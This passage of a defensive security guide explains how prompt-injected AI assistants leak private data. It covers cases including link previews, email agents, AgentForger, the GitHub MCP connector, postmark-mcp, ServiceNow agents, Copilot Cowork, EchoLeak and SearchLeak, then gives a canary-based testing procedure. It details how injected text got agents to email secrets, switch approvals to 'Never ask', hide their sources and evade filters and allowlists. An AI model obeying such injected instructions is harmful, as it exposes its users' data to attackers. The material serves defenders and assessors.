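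In this case the assistant's message goes only to the user, in the user's own chat. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram* documentation, a reply to a Telegram message always goes back to Telegram, and "the model does not pick channels". This prevents the model from sending the reply to the wrong app, but Telegram's preview fetcher still contacts the attacker's server.

By default, OpenClaw also prevents strangers who find the agent on Telegram from using it until the owner approves them. This wouldn't stop the attack in PromptArmor's example, because the attacker never sends the agent a message. The instruction arrives in material that the agent reads for its owner, who has full permission to use the agent.

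A person who pastes a link into Telegram can remove the preview before sending the message. When OpenClaw writes the message, its owner sees the link only after the agent has sent it. As of May 2026, OpenClaw by default posted the beginning of an answer and kept editing the message as the model wrote more. A link near the beginning could therefore reach Telegram before the answer was complete, which may have left less time for any check. By late August, OpenClaw instead showed a temporary status message by default while it worked and sent the finished answer separately.

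OpenClaw's documentation from both May and late August 2026 says link previews are on unless the user turns them off. Six months after PromptArmor's warning, someone who set up OpenClaw with Telegram and left this setting alone would still have had previews on.

### PromptArmor's public test

PromptArmor suspected that many other combinations of assistant and messaging app had the same problem, so it set up a website where people could test their own. When an app requested a preview, the site recorded the request and any data in the link. It also counted the preview fetchers that visited, such as Slack's and Telegram's. Volunteers could claim their own entries and name the assistant responsible, or report that their assistant's link had produced no preview. PromptArmor has since closed the test.

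TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, a news report on the research, lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, among the affected combinations. It also lists Slack and Discord. The account is second-hand but fits how those platforms make previews.

A request in the site's log is good evidence that a combination can leak. If an assistant writes a link containing test data and the site receives that data in even one request from the app's fetcher, then the leak is possible with those settings.

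The number of requests is much less informative. Suppose the site recorded 300 requests from one app and 30 from another. The first app might leak more often, ten times as many of its users might have tried the test, or its fetcher might make several requests for each link, as Slack's does. To calculate how often a combination leaks, PromptArmor would have needed to know how many times people tried it, including failed attempts that nobody reported.

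The assistant's identity is also less certain than the app's. Slack's fetcher includes its name when it requests a page, but nothing in the request identifies the assistant that wrote the link. Identifying the assistant therefore depended on volunteers describing their set-ups correctly.

A report of no preview is even weaker evidence. The user or an administrator may have turned previews off, or the app may have had a stored copy of the page and made no new request. The assistant may also have declined to write the link, so the test never reached the preview stage. None of these would show that the combination is safe for another user with different settings.

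The volunteers were also trying to make the test work, whereas an attacker has to get the assistant to write the link without the user's help. The test therefore shows what happens after the assistant writes a link. If an app requests every link it receives, a real attack will leak data whenever the injected instruction gets the assistant to write one. How often that happens depends on the model and on how the developer has set up the assistant.

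## Messages the assistant sends to other people and services

Turning off link previews would not protect Dana's access code if her assistant can also email it to the customer, because the attacker would then need only a mailbox to receive it.

An assistant can also leak data through chat posts, calendar invitations, comments on tickets or code, and shared documents. In the simplest case, the message names an outsider as a recipient. An outsider can also read what the assistant writes in a public or shared place, or receive a hidden copy from a malicious connector. An assistant that can't send anything itself may pass the job to another assistant that can.

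### Email to an address the attacker chose

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack on a simplified replica of a customer service agent. The consultancy McKinsey built the original with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft featured it in a video. Sharbat's team at the security company Zenity built the replica, which read every email that arrived in a mailbox, looked up missing details about the customer and forwarded the request to the right employee. In doing these tasks, it met all three of Willison's conditions.

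The team first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. They then sent an email that posed as a correction to the agent's instructions and asked it to send the contents of one file to an outside address. The file listed customer accounts and the employees responsible for them. The agent sent the list within seconds. A similar email extracted customer records from Salesforce, the sales database the team had connected to the agent. Nobody at the receiving end had to click or approve anything.

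The amounts leaked were small. The file had about ten rows, though Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 at a time. The other reply contained dozens of customer records, as many as fitted into one email. The test also doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked data. Still, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose author admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, calls this one sobering.

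Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid an $8,000 bounty and issued a fix on 24 April 2025, two months after the report. In the team's tests, the fix seemed to be mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. Sharbat expected attackers to get past it by rewording their instructions, and recommended limiting which addresses can trigger an agent. That is sensible for an internal tool but of little use for a customer service mailbox, which has to accept mail from strangers.

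An attacker can deliver the instruction through a form as easily as through an email. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record of a later flaw that Capsule Security found. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), text typed into a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, had a similar flaw. Without logging in, an attacker could use a public sales enquiry form to make the agent email out the details of other potential customers.

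Microsoft patched its flaw on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a little-known news site. The site also reports that data could still leak after the patch, but that claim needs better confirmation. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce initially treated the email route as a customer configuration issue, and that Capsule disagreed. Salesforce has since made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email, according to Claw Times.

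Phishing emails written for people may also work on AI assistants. *Could Your AI Email Agent Be Tricked Into Handing Over AWS Keys* (Gupta, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent to Gmail and internal tools, then sent it the sort of phishing emails that criminals send to people. Well-written requests were enough to make the agent send cloud access keys, database passwords and an export of customer records to an outside Gmail address. The account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells privacy products. If it is accurate, a filter that looks for instructions to an AI system would have found little in these emails.

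### AgentForger

In these cases, the company had already built the agent and decided what it could do. In June 2026, Zenity Labs found a way to make an employee's ChatGPT account build a new agent for the attacker. Zenity called the attack AgentForger and announced it on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*.

The attack used Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets employees describe an agent in ordinary language and have a builder set it up. It worked like this:

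1. The attacker emailed an employee a link to the real ChatGPT website. The link's address contained instructions for the builder.
2. The employee, who was logged in, clicked the link. The page submitted the instructions immediately, without waiting for the employee to confirm them.
3. The builder created an agent and attached services that the employee had connected to ChatGPT in the past, such as Outlook and Slack. Because those connections already existed, no new consent screen appeared.
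4. The builder changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask", published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
5. The builder started a preview. This ran the agent on the employee's real accounts, with approvals already off.
6. On each scheduled run, the agent looked for new orders in emails from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results.

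The employee had to click once, but the later leaks needed no clicks. Zenity Labs says the employee would see no sign that the agent was running, although the builder opened in their browser at the start.

In a demonstration, the researchers gave the agent a series of orders. When they asked for a map of the organisation, it compiled a report on people, roles, projects and recurring meetings from mail, chat, files and calendars. When they asked for anything important in the company's files and email, it found the terms of a planned acquisition, a board presentation about job cuts and a list of employees with their pay. They also told it to search Slack for passwords, and it emailed those back too.

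The agent also created a calendar invitation with an attendee whom the attacker controlled. An invitation sends its title and description to every attendee, so it can carry data like an email, but people who check outgoing mail may not think to check it. In Teams, the agent asked the employee's colleagues to confirm their login on a fake page. That message contained no private data, but the page could have collected their passwords for the attacker.

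Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that OpenAI removed the part of the link's address that carried the instructions. Attackers can no longer send instructions this way. But the researchers also blamed the builder for letting the same instructions change approval settings and schedules, and neither account says whether OpenAI changed this. It is therefore unconfirmed whether an attacker who reached the builder another way could still turn approvals off.

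### Private data in a public place

An assistant can leak data without messaging the attacker, by writing it somewhere the attacker can read. GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, keeps each project in a public or private repository. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an issue posted on a public repository can expose private ones through GitHub's official MCP connector. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories, then posted an issue on the game with an instruction to add information about its author. When the user asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The pull request revealed the names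 of the user's private projects, the user's salary, and their plans to move to South America.

Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user by default to confirm each use of a tool, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who read the request would have seen something ordinary, an assistant proposing a change to the project it had been asked about.

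The connector's code worked correctly, so the researchers argue that GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem with a patch. They propose a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent in their demonstration could have read the issue but not the private repositories. The rule would also block legitimate work that spans several repositories. Because it covers only GitHub, an agent could still copy data from the user's mail or files on their computer into a public issue.

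GitHub (2025) later made its hosted connector scan what an assistant submits when working with a public repository. The connector blocks the action if it finds a secret, such as an access token, but the user can usually override the block. GitHub warns that other private data will still get through. The scan would probably not have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because a salary and a plan to move abroad don't look like credentials. It might also miss Dana's code, since r7-4419 could just as easily be a part number.

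Shared documents carry the same risk on a smaller scale. If the customer can still open the document that Dana's assistant read, the assistant could leak the code by leaving a comment in it, which the customer would see when they opened their file.

### A connector that adds a hidden recipient

In all these cases, text from an attacker changed what the assistant did. But a malicious connector can leak the assistant's messages even when the assistant works as intended.

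Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. A developer copied the code of its official MCP connector and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. Early versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that BCC'd the developer on every email, sending him a copy the other recipients couldn't see. Koi, a company that sells tools for screening such packages, discovered the change and described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

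The assistant gives the connector a recipient, a subject and some text, and the connector adds the extra address on its own before passing the email to Postmark. If Dana were asked to approve the draft, she would see only the correct recipient. The assistant's log would not show the extra address either. Koi advises companies to search their email logs for the developer's address, because those logs record what was actually sent.

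The scale of the theft is much less certain than the method. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and treated each as a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and puts all downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. That total is only slightly more than Koi's weekly figure, and some of the downloads may have been of earlier, harmless versions.

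The developer didn't answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. As with Anthropic's archived Slack connector, this didn't affect copies people had already installed, which would keep sending him their email.

### One assistant asks another to do it

Limiting what one assistant can do helps less if it can call on others. ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support tickets and internal requests, has a set of agents called Now Assist. When one agent can't finish a task, the platform can look for another that can.

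Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads tickets to summarise and categorise them, while the other can read, create and change records. Costello also set up a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack went as follows:

1. The user opened a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another, private ticket into this one, and to find a more capable agent if it couldn't do so itself.
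2. An administrator asked the first agent to categorise the user's ticket.
3. The first agent couldn't change records, so the platform brought in the second one.
4. The second agent read the private ticket and copied its text into the user's ticket. It could do this because it was working with the administrator's permissions.
5. The user opened their own ticket and read the private text.

The first agent had no tool for copying the data anywhere, so an audit of it alone would have found it fairly harmless. Combining the agents created the leak. The user in Costello's test had a low-level account, but at a company that lets customers open tickets, the user could be an outsider. In other tests, he got agents to email data out of the system and to give an attacker the administrator's role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

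Three defaults let the agents find each other. The available language models supported the feature, the platform put agents in the same team when an administrator published them to the same chat channel, and each published agent was visible to its teammates. Costello found that people often didn't realise their agents had been grouped. The Hacker News (2025), which reported the finding in November, quotes him as saying that this was expected behaviour under those defaults and "isn't a bug in the AI".

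ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but in early 2026 the feature was still on by default. Costello argued that companies should have to switch it on themselves. He told AdExchanger that only a human check would really fix the problem, but conceded that this would defeat some of the purpose of automation.

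Costello's article for AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring agents, also offers less drastic measures. An administrator can require supervision only for tools that change records or send email, and can split agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't reach one that edits them. Customers can make these changes, as ServiceNow says, but those who don't know that their agents can recruit each other have no reason to. This is a good argument for Costello's position on the default.

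### Why a filter on web destinations misses these leaks

Lan and colleagues tested a list of approved destinations, which worked because the agent was trying to contact the attacker's server directly. But when an assistant sends a message, it contacts a service the company has approved, and that service delivers the data.

Suppose Dana's assistant uses Outlook. Its request to send an email goes to Microsoft's servers whether the recipient is a colleague or the attacker. The recipient's address is encrypted inside the request, so a firewall that checks only which server the assistant is contacting can't read it. Microsoft then delivers the email from its own network, which Dana's company doesn't control. The company could block Microsoft's servers, but that would also stop legitimate mail.

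| Case | Where the assistant or connector sends the data | What would reveal the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent | The company's mail service | An outside recipient, with records about other customers in the text |
| AgentForger | The employee's mail service | Repeated reports to the same outside address |
| GitHub connector | GitHub | Private information in text meant for a public repository |
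| postmark-mcp | Postmark | An extra recipient, visible only after the connector has added it |
| ServiceNow agents | Another ticket on the same platform | Text from a private ticket in one that other people can read |

Checking the recipient would catch some of these leaks. The check would be awkward to apply to a customer service agent, whose job is to write to people outside the company. It would not help in the GitHub and ServiceNow cases, which have no recipient to check. In those cases, the software would need to check who can read the place where the assistant is writing. For postmark-mcp, the recipient is still correct when the assistant passes the message to the connector, so the check would have to come later, at the mail service.

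Checking the content is harder still, because the same customer record may be fine in a reply to that customer and a leak in a reply to anyone else. The software has to identify whom the data concerns as well as what it looks like. A model can also reword what it has read. The agent compiled AgentForger's map of the organisation from several services into a new document, so a filter that searched outgoing mail for copies of confidential files could have missed it.

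## Messages that leak when they are displayed

A message that Dana's assistant sends only to Dana will pass a check on recipients, but it can still leak the access code when her mail or chat program loads an image from an outside server.

Marketing companies have long tracked who opens their emails by adding an image too small to see. The image has a different address in each recipient's email, so a request to load it identifies the reader. An assistant that follows an injected instruction can put private data in the image's address instead.

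An image request goes out when somebody opens the message, whereas the platform usually requests a link preview around the time someone posts the link. Each new reader may cause another image request.

Johann Rehberger reported this kind of leak in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he says that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address it, and that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were among the products that needed fixes soon afterwards. Newer Microsoft products have still leaked data in similar ways.

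### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's agent for Microsoft 365 customers, offered through a preview programme. It runs on Microsoft's servers, mostly with Anthropic's Claude models, and can read almost anything its user can, including mail, chats and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Users can extend it with skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. Cowork loads these automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive, so administrators have little oversight of them. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) points out that Microsoft does not validate the skills users add.

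PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report from May 2026, demonstrates an attack that starts with a poisoned skill:

1. The user finds a skill file online and uploads it. Five of its 81 lines contain the injection, and they are about as long as the others.
2. The user asks Cowork to review what they worked on that week, and Cowork uses the skill.
3. The injected lines describe a service that supposedly makes document previews for the review. To use it, Cowork retrieves a download link for each recent file. These links need no login, so anyone who has one can download the file.
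4. Cowork writes a Teams message with images stored on the attacker's server. It puts the download links in the images' addresses.
5. Cowork sends the message to the user immediately, without asking for approval.
6. The user opens the message. Teams requests the images, and the download links reach the attacker's server.
7. The attacker downloads the files, which in this demonstration contained financial and personal data.

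An image's address can hold about a page of text, but a download link placed in it can expose a whole file of any size. PromptArmor does not say how long the links keep working. If they expire quickly, a user who opened the message a week later would leak only links that no longer work.

The user had little chance of catching the attack. Cowork's activity record showed that Cowork had posted a message but not the message's contents, even when the user clicked on the entry. To inspect the message, the user had to open it in Teams, which caused the leak. Emails that Cowork sends to its user can leak data in the same way when the user opens them in Outlook.

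A skill suits an attacker because models normally take instructions from skills, but a web page or another connector could also supply the injected text.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, which are too few to give a reliable success rate. The wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill. On its automatic setting, Cowork switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers selected Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two, the same injection leaked more files because the model searched more thoroughly and included every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions.

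Users can also schedule Cowork to repeat a task, such as a weekly review. With the poisoned skill in place, each unattended run could collect that week's new files. The data would leave only when the user opened the message, but someone who schedules a weekly review presumably intends to read it.

### Microsoft's response on Cowork

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork did not ask before sending messages to the user, and that users had no setting to change this. This exception seems reasonable if the only worry is sending data to the wrong person.

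PromptArmor treated the leak as a design risk rather than a specific bug, and published it as a warning to users. Its report includes no response from Microsoft. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork still stated that sensitive actions need explicit approval. Microsoft's training page *Explore how Cowork works* makes a slightly weaker claim, that Cowork "typically" pauses before it sends something. In August, Microsoft mitigated a separate Cowork flaw, which PromptArmor describes in *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, but whether the exception for messages to the user still exists is unconfirmed.

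Administrators can stop Cowork from retrieving download links by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site or for files with a particular sensitivity label. People can then view the files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. The block is only a partial fix, because Cowork can still read the files, and an injected instruction could presumably make it copy a few lines of their text, instead of a download link, into an image's address.

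### EchoLeak

EchoLeak describes an attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chat assistant that answers questions using the user's mail, files and Teams chats. Copilot couldn't send messages, but the data leaked when the user's browser displayed its answer.

Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and published it that June. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with the company's own documents. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in Copilot's context and add it to the address of an image in the answer.

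Copilot had several protections that should have prevented this. The discoverers' own account, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack got past each one:

| Protection | Its purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | To keep injected instructions from reaching the model | The email appeared to address its human reader and never mentioned AI |
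| Link filter | To remove outside links and images from answers | It missed a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line |
| The browser's content rules | To load images only from approved servers | An approved Microsoft server fetched the outside address |
| Source references | To show which material Copilot used | The email asked its reader never to refer to it |

The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email without knowing what the employee would ask. The researchers wrote one long email with sections on personnel matters such as leave and starting a new job, and repeated the instructions in every section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

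EchoLeak was a zero-click leak because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything in the answer, though they did have to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune report, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, the email takes effect when Copilot retrieves it to answer a question.

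### The Microsoft service that fetched the attacker's address

A website can send the browser a content security policy, a set of rules that includes an allowlist of servers from which the page may load images. Copilot's allowlist had dozens of entries, mostly Microsoft's own domains. The browser would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, so the researchers looked for an approved server that would make the request for them.

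They first found a SharePoint address that would fetch an outside page, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The allowlist covered every server under teams.microsoft.com, so the browser could request an "image" from it. The request included the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it, and the Teams server then contacted that address. The browser's rules apply only to the browser's own requests, so they did not block the one Teams made.

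Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this Teams service a "preview API". They worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, and Ravia gives the service's address but does not explain what Microsoft built it for. Still, the service was probably part of the preview system, because the preview thumbnails that Positive Security examined in Teams came from a Microsoft domain. Serving them from there requires a service that fetches outside images on request. Microsoft's public statement does not mention the service.

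If so, a preview service leaked the data even though nobody had posted a link in Teams. Turning off previews in Teams might not have helped, because the browser contacted the service directly.

### The repair

Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025 and found further problems in May. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It said the flaw had not affected any customers.

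Microsoft did not explain in its statement which gaps it closed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and reportedly has options to limit its use of outside messages.

The discoverers gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have prevented the leak. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have done so, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, notes that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. That setting would have kept the attacker's email out of the model's context, but it would also have made Copilot useless for summarising mail from an organisation's own customers.

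Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Later leaks from Copilot's answers

In autumn 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display a small web page inside a chat, a feature called HTML preview. Unlike a link preview, this shows a page that Copilot has written. The feature removed ordinary image tags but still accepted style sheets, which control a page's appearance and can load background pictures and fonts from outside servers.

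The browser's content rules blocked some of these requests, but the rules varied with the application Copilot ran in. They were looser for fonts than for images, so Embrace The Red's demonstrations used fonts. In one, the user opened a shared Word document and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document made Copilot find an email containing a code, put the email's contents in a font's address and open the preview. The user didn't have to click anything. Rehberger reported the flaw in October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 5 March 2026.

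He also combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory. A poisoned document could plant an instruction there telling Copilot to use a preview with an outside font to display any password the user later discussed. The leak could then happen in a new conversation, long after the user had closed the document. Microsoft reported this version fixed in December 2025.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw that closely resembles EchoLeak. The user had to click a link to Microsoft's real website with instructions for Copilot in the address, much as in the AgentForger attack. Copilot then searched the user's mail and wrote an image address containing an email's subject line, which can include a login code.

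Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any page code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. As in EchoLeak, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Varonis advises developers to check their allowlists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users, since attackers can use such a service to send data out.

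### A log page that displayed a blocked answer

An application can block a dangerous answer and still leak it through another program that keeps a copy. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates this with a mock tool for verifying bank customers' identities. The tool used an OpenAI model and combined customers' private details with material from the web.

One of the web pages contained a prompt injection that made the model put a customer's details into an image address in its answer. A second model checked the answer, classified it as malicious and blocked it, so the bank's employee never saw it and no data leaked.

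OpenAI also kept the answer in its log viewer, a page where developers can review their applications' output. The viewer interpreted Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and loaded any images. Because the application had flagged and blocked the answer, the developer had a reason to open the conversation and find out what had gone wrong. When they did, their browser requested the image, and the customer's details reached the attacker.

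Applications that removed images from answers, restricted image requests in the browser or displayed only plain text were exposed too, because none of these defences controlled what OpenAI's page did. PromptArmor gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search product, which removed an image and left an odd, empty reply. A user might give such a reply a thumbs-down, which could prompt a developer to look at the original. The researchers did not show that Perplexity's data leaked this way.

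Several of OpenAI's pages for building and testing assistants, including the previews in its Agent Builder, also loaded outside images. A developer could therefore leak data while testing an assistant, before releasing it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that screens such reports for OpenAI. After four follow-ups, the report was closed on 4 December as not applicable. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI itself had not seen the report. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, and on 22 January 2026 it reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way. PromptArmor's timeline ends there, so whether OpenAI has finished the fix is unconfirmed.

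### Every program that displays the text is another sink

PromptArmor's *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot?* points out that displaying an assistant's output can by itself cause a request. Every program that later displays the text can therefore leak data, including programs the assistant's developer doesn't control.

Dana's summary goes to one team chat but could appear in many places. A colleague might read it in an inbox, in a phone notification or in an email listing missed messages. The assistant's developer might see it in a log, and an administrator might see it on a dashboard that tracks the company's assistants.

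Each of these programs has its own rules for images. A program that displays plain text shows a Markdown image as a line of text, but another program may request the image. Many notifications show only text and would cause no request. The researchers in these cases did not test notifications or missed-message emails, so Dana's company would have to test its own.

Loading images through the platform's own servers hides readers' IP addresses but not an access code in the image's address. EchoLeak relied on a server that fetched images this way.

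Microsoft says Cowork's approval dialog shows the full message so that the user can check it before it goes out. If a dialog like this loaded external images, it would leak the data before the user had decided whether to send it.

Investigators need to be careful for the same reason. If an administrator at Dana's company suspects a leak and opens the summary in the usual viewer, the viewer may send the code to the attacker. Reading the unformatted text in a plain text editor would avoid this.

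## How assessors find and measure these leaks

Dana's assistant can leak the access code and still give her an accurate reply, so an assessor has to check where the data goes. Assessors usually plant a canary value, a unique, harmless marker that looks like private data, and give the assistant a chance to send it to a server they control. If the marker arrives, there is a leak, and the server's log shows when it happened and usually which program made the request.

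The assessor needs the company's permission and should also check what the chat platform allows, because the test sends requests through the platform's servers. Lan and colleagues tested only software on their own machines, partly to avoid breaching commercial products' terms of service.

### The test, step by step

1. List every source the assistant can read and every sink its output can reach. The sinks include programs that display the output later, such as mail programs, phone notifications, log viewers and dashboards. If the assistant keeps a memory or earlier conversations, those are sources too.
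2. Mark which sources can enter the same session, and which sinks the assistant can use while they are there. Two connectors that nobody can enable together don't need a joint test.
3. Plant the canary in a test copy of the private source. It should have the same format as the real data, because a model or a filter may treat an obvious dummy differently. For Dana's access code, r7-4419, the assessor might use r7-9951.
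4. Have the assistant post an address on the assessor's server with the canary in it. In the first run, the assessor asks for this openly, as the user. This shows whether the platform requests the link, whatever the model does with injected text. In later runs, the request comes from a test document, as it would in an attack.
5. Read the server's log, which should record the time, full address, IP address and user agent of every request. To catch leaks through host names, the assessor also has to run the name server for the test domain and log its queries.
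6. Identify the program that made each request from its user agent and the timing.
7. Repeat the task with a benign control, the same document without the instruction. If the canary still arrives, the injection was not the cause.
8. Repair the leak and run the same test again. Each run needs a new address, because the platform may have stored the preview of an old one.

An empty log can also mean that the server was down or that a firewall blocked the test. The assessor can rule this out by requesting a page from the server before and after each run.

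Embrace The Red's advisory on Anthropic's Slack connector follows part of this procedure. After Rehberger's harmless test message appeared in his server's log, he turned off link and media previews in the connector's two message-sending functions and found that Slack no longer unfurled the link. He reports no control run and doesn't say whether he checked the log again or only saw that the preview card was gone. Only the log could confirm the fix, because Slack may request a link without showing a card.

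### Reading the log

Suppose the assistant posts a summary at 10:00:00 that contains a link and an image, both on the assessor's server. The link's path begins with "chat" and the image's with "image", and both end with the canary. The log might contain these entries:

| Time | User agent | Path | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:41:17 | None | / | An automated scanner found the server; there is no canary, so no leak |
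| 10:00:01 | Slackbot-LinkExpanding | /chat/r7-9951 | Slack fetched the link for a preview |
| 10:06:30 | A web browser | /chat/r7-9951 | Somebody clicked the link |
| 14:22:05 | A mail program | /image/r7-9951 | A colleague opened an emailed copy of the summary |

The canary is stronger evidence than the user agent. Anybody can send a request with Slack's user agent, but a stranger who came across the server wouldn't know the canary. To confirm which program made the request, the assessor can check whether the IP address belongs to the platform.

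Timing helps distinguish link previews from displayed images, which load only when somebody opens the message. The assessor should therefore open the message in one program at a time and note the time of each opening. If the message was sent at 10:00:00 and the canary arrived earlier, the software fetched the link from the draft.

### Sources and sinks in Dana's case

Dana's task has one untrusted source, the customer's document, and one private source, the engineers' channel. The table lists the sinks to test.

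| Sink | Can the document make it carry the code? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Links and images that load when the assistant opens the document | No, because the assistant has not read the code yet | Check for requests before the search |
| Search words sent to the chat connector | Only in a further search, after the first one finds the code | Read the connector's log |
| A link in the team post | Yes | Post a link with the canary |
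| An email to the customer | Yes | Send it to a test mailbox outside the company |
| An image in the summary | Yes | Open the summary in each program that displays it |
| The developer's log viewer | Yes | Open the stored conversation there |

The "no" in the first row depends on the order of events. If Dana opens another document from the customer later in the same conversation, the code is already in the context, and anything that loads with that document could carry it. So the assessor should test a long session as well as a fresh one.

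The number of combinations grows quickly as users add connectors. If Dana also connects her mailbox, it counts as both a private and an untrusted source, because it holds private mail and anyone can send mail to it. The assistant then has two untrusted sources (the document and the mailbox) and three private ones (the channel, the mailbox and earlier conversations). With six sinks, that makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 combinations.

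### Automated flow analysis

Software can do part of this work by reading the definition of each tool that the connectors offer and labeling whether it returns text from strangers, returns private data or sends data out. The software then lists the combinations of tools in one session that would make a leak possible. In Dana's case, it would flag the combination of the document reader, the channel search and the posting tool.

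Attackers can use the same inventory. MITRE D3FEND's *Tool Definitions* describes adversaries who find out which tools an agent has, since they can learn from the list where the private data is and how to get it out, for example by email.

The analysis depends on accurate labels. A posting tool that can write to only one private channel looks internal, so a program might not label it as a sink, even though Slack will send requests to any server named in a post. The tool's definition would not have revealed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, because the developer added it in the connector's code. ServiceNow's platform brought in another agent during the task, so an analysis of the first agent's tools would have missed the route. When the program does find a route, an assessor still has to plant a canary to learn whether data gets through.

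Lan and colleagues propose tracking data while the agent runs, using taint analysis, an established technique. The system would mark text from a web page as tainted when it arrives, then do the same to any tool input the text influenced. When tainted input reached a sensitive sink, such as a web request, the system could block it, ask the user or record it for later. The mark depends on where the data came from rather than what it looks like, so it would remain even if the attacker split a password into harmless-looking pieces.

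They did not build or test this system. If it blocked all tainted output, it would block the summary Dana asked for, because even an honest summary of the customer's document takes its text from a tainted source. The system would need to detect whether the summary also contains the private code, but the model had both texts in its context when it wrote the summary, and nobody can reliably tell which words influenced which. If the system treated everything in the context as influencing all of the output, it would flag almost every message.

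Assessors can also do a flow analysis by hand. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of the US research organisation MITRE, mapped attacks on OpenClaw to a catalogue of known techniques and drew the sequence of steps. It then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on, which are good places for defenders to start.

### Standard names for the findings

The catalogue is MITRE ATLAS, a public list of the ways people attack AI systems. Its entry numbers let an assessor at one company describe a leak so that others can recognise it. Four of its entries cover most of Dana's case:

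| In Dana's case | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| The customer's document contains a hidden instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The assistant reads the code in the private channel | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) |
| The assistant puts the code in an email or a post | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |
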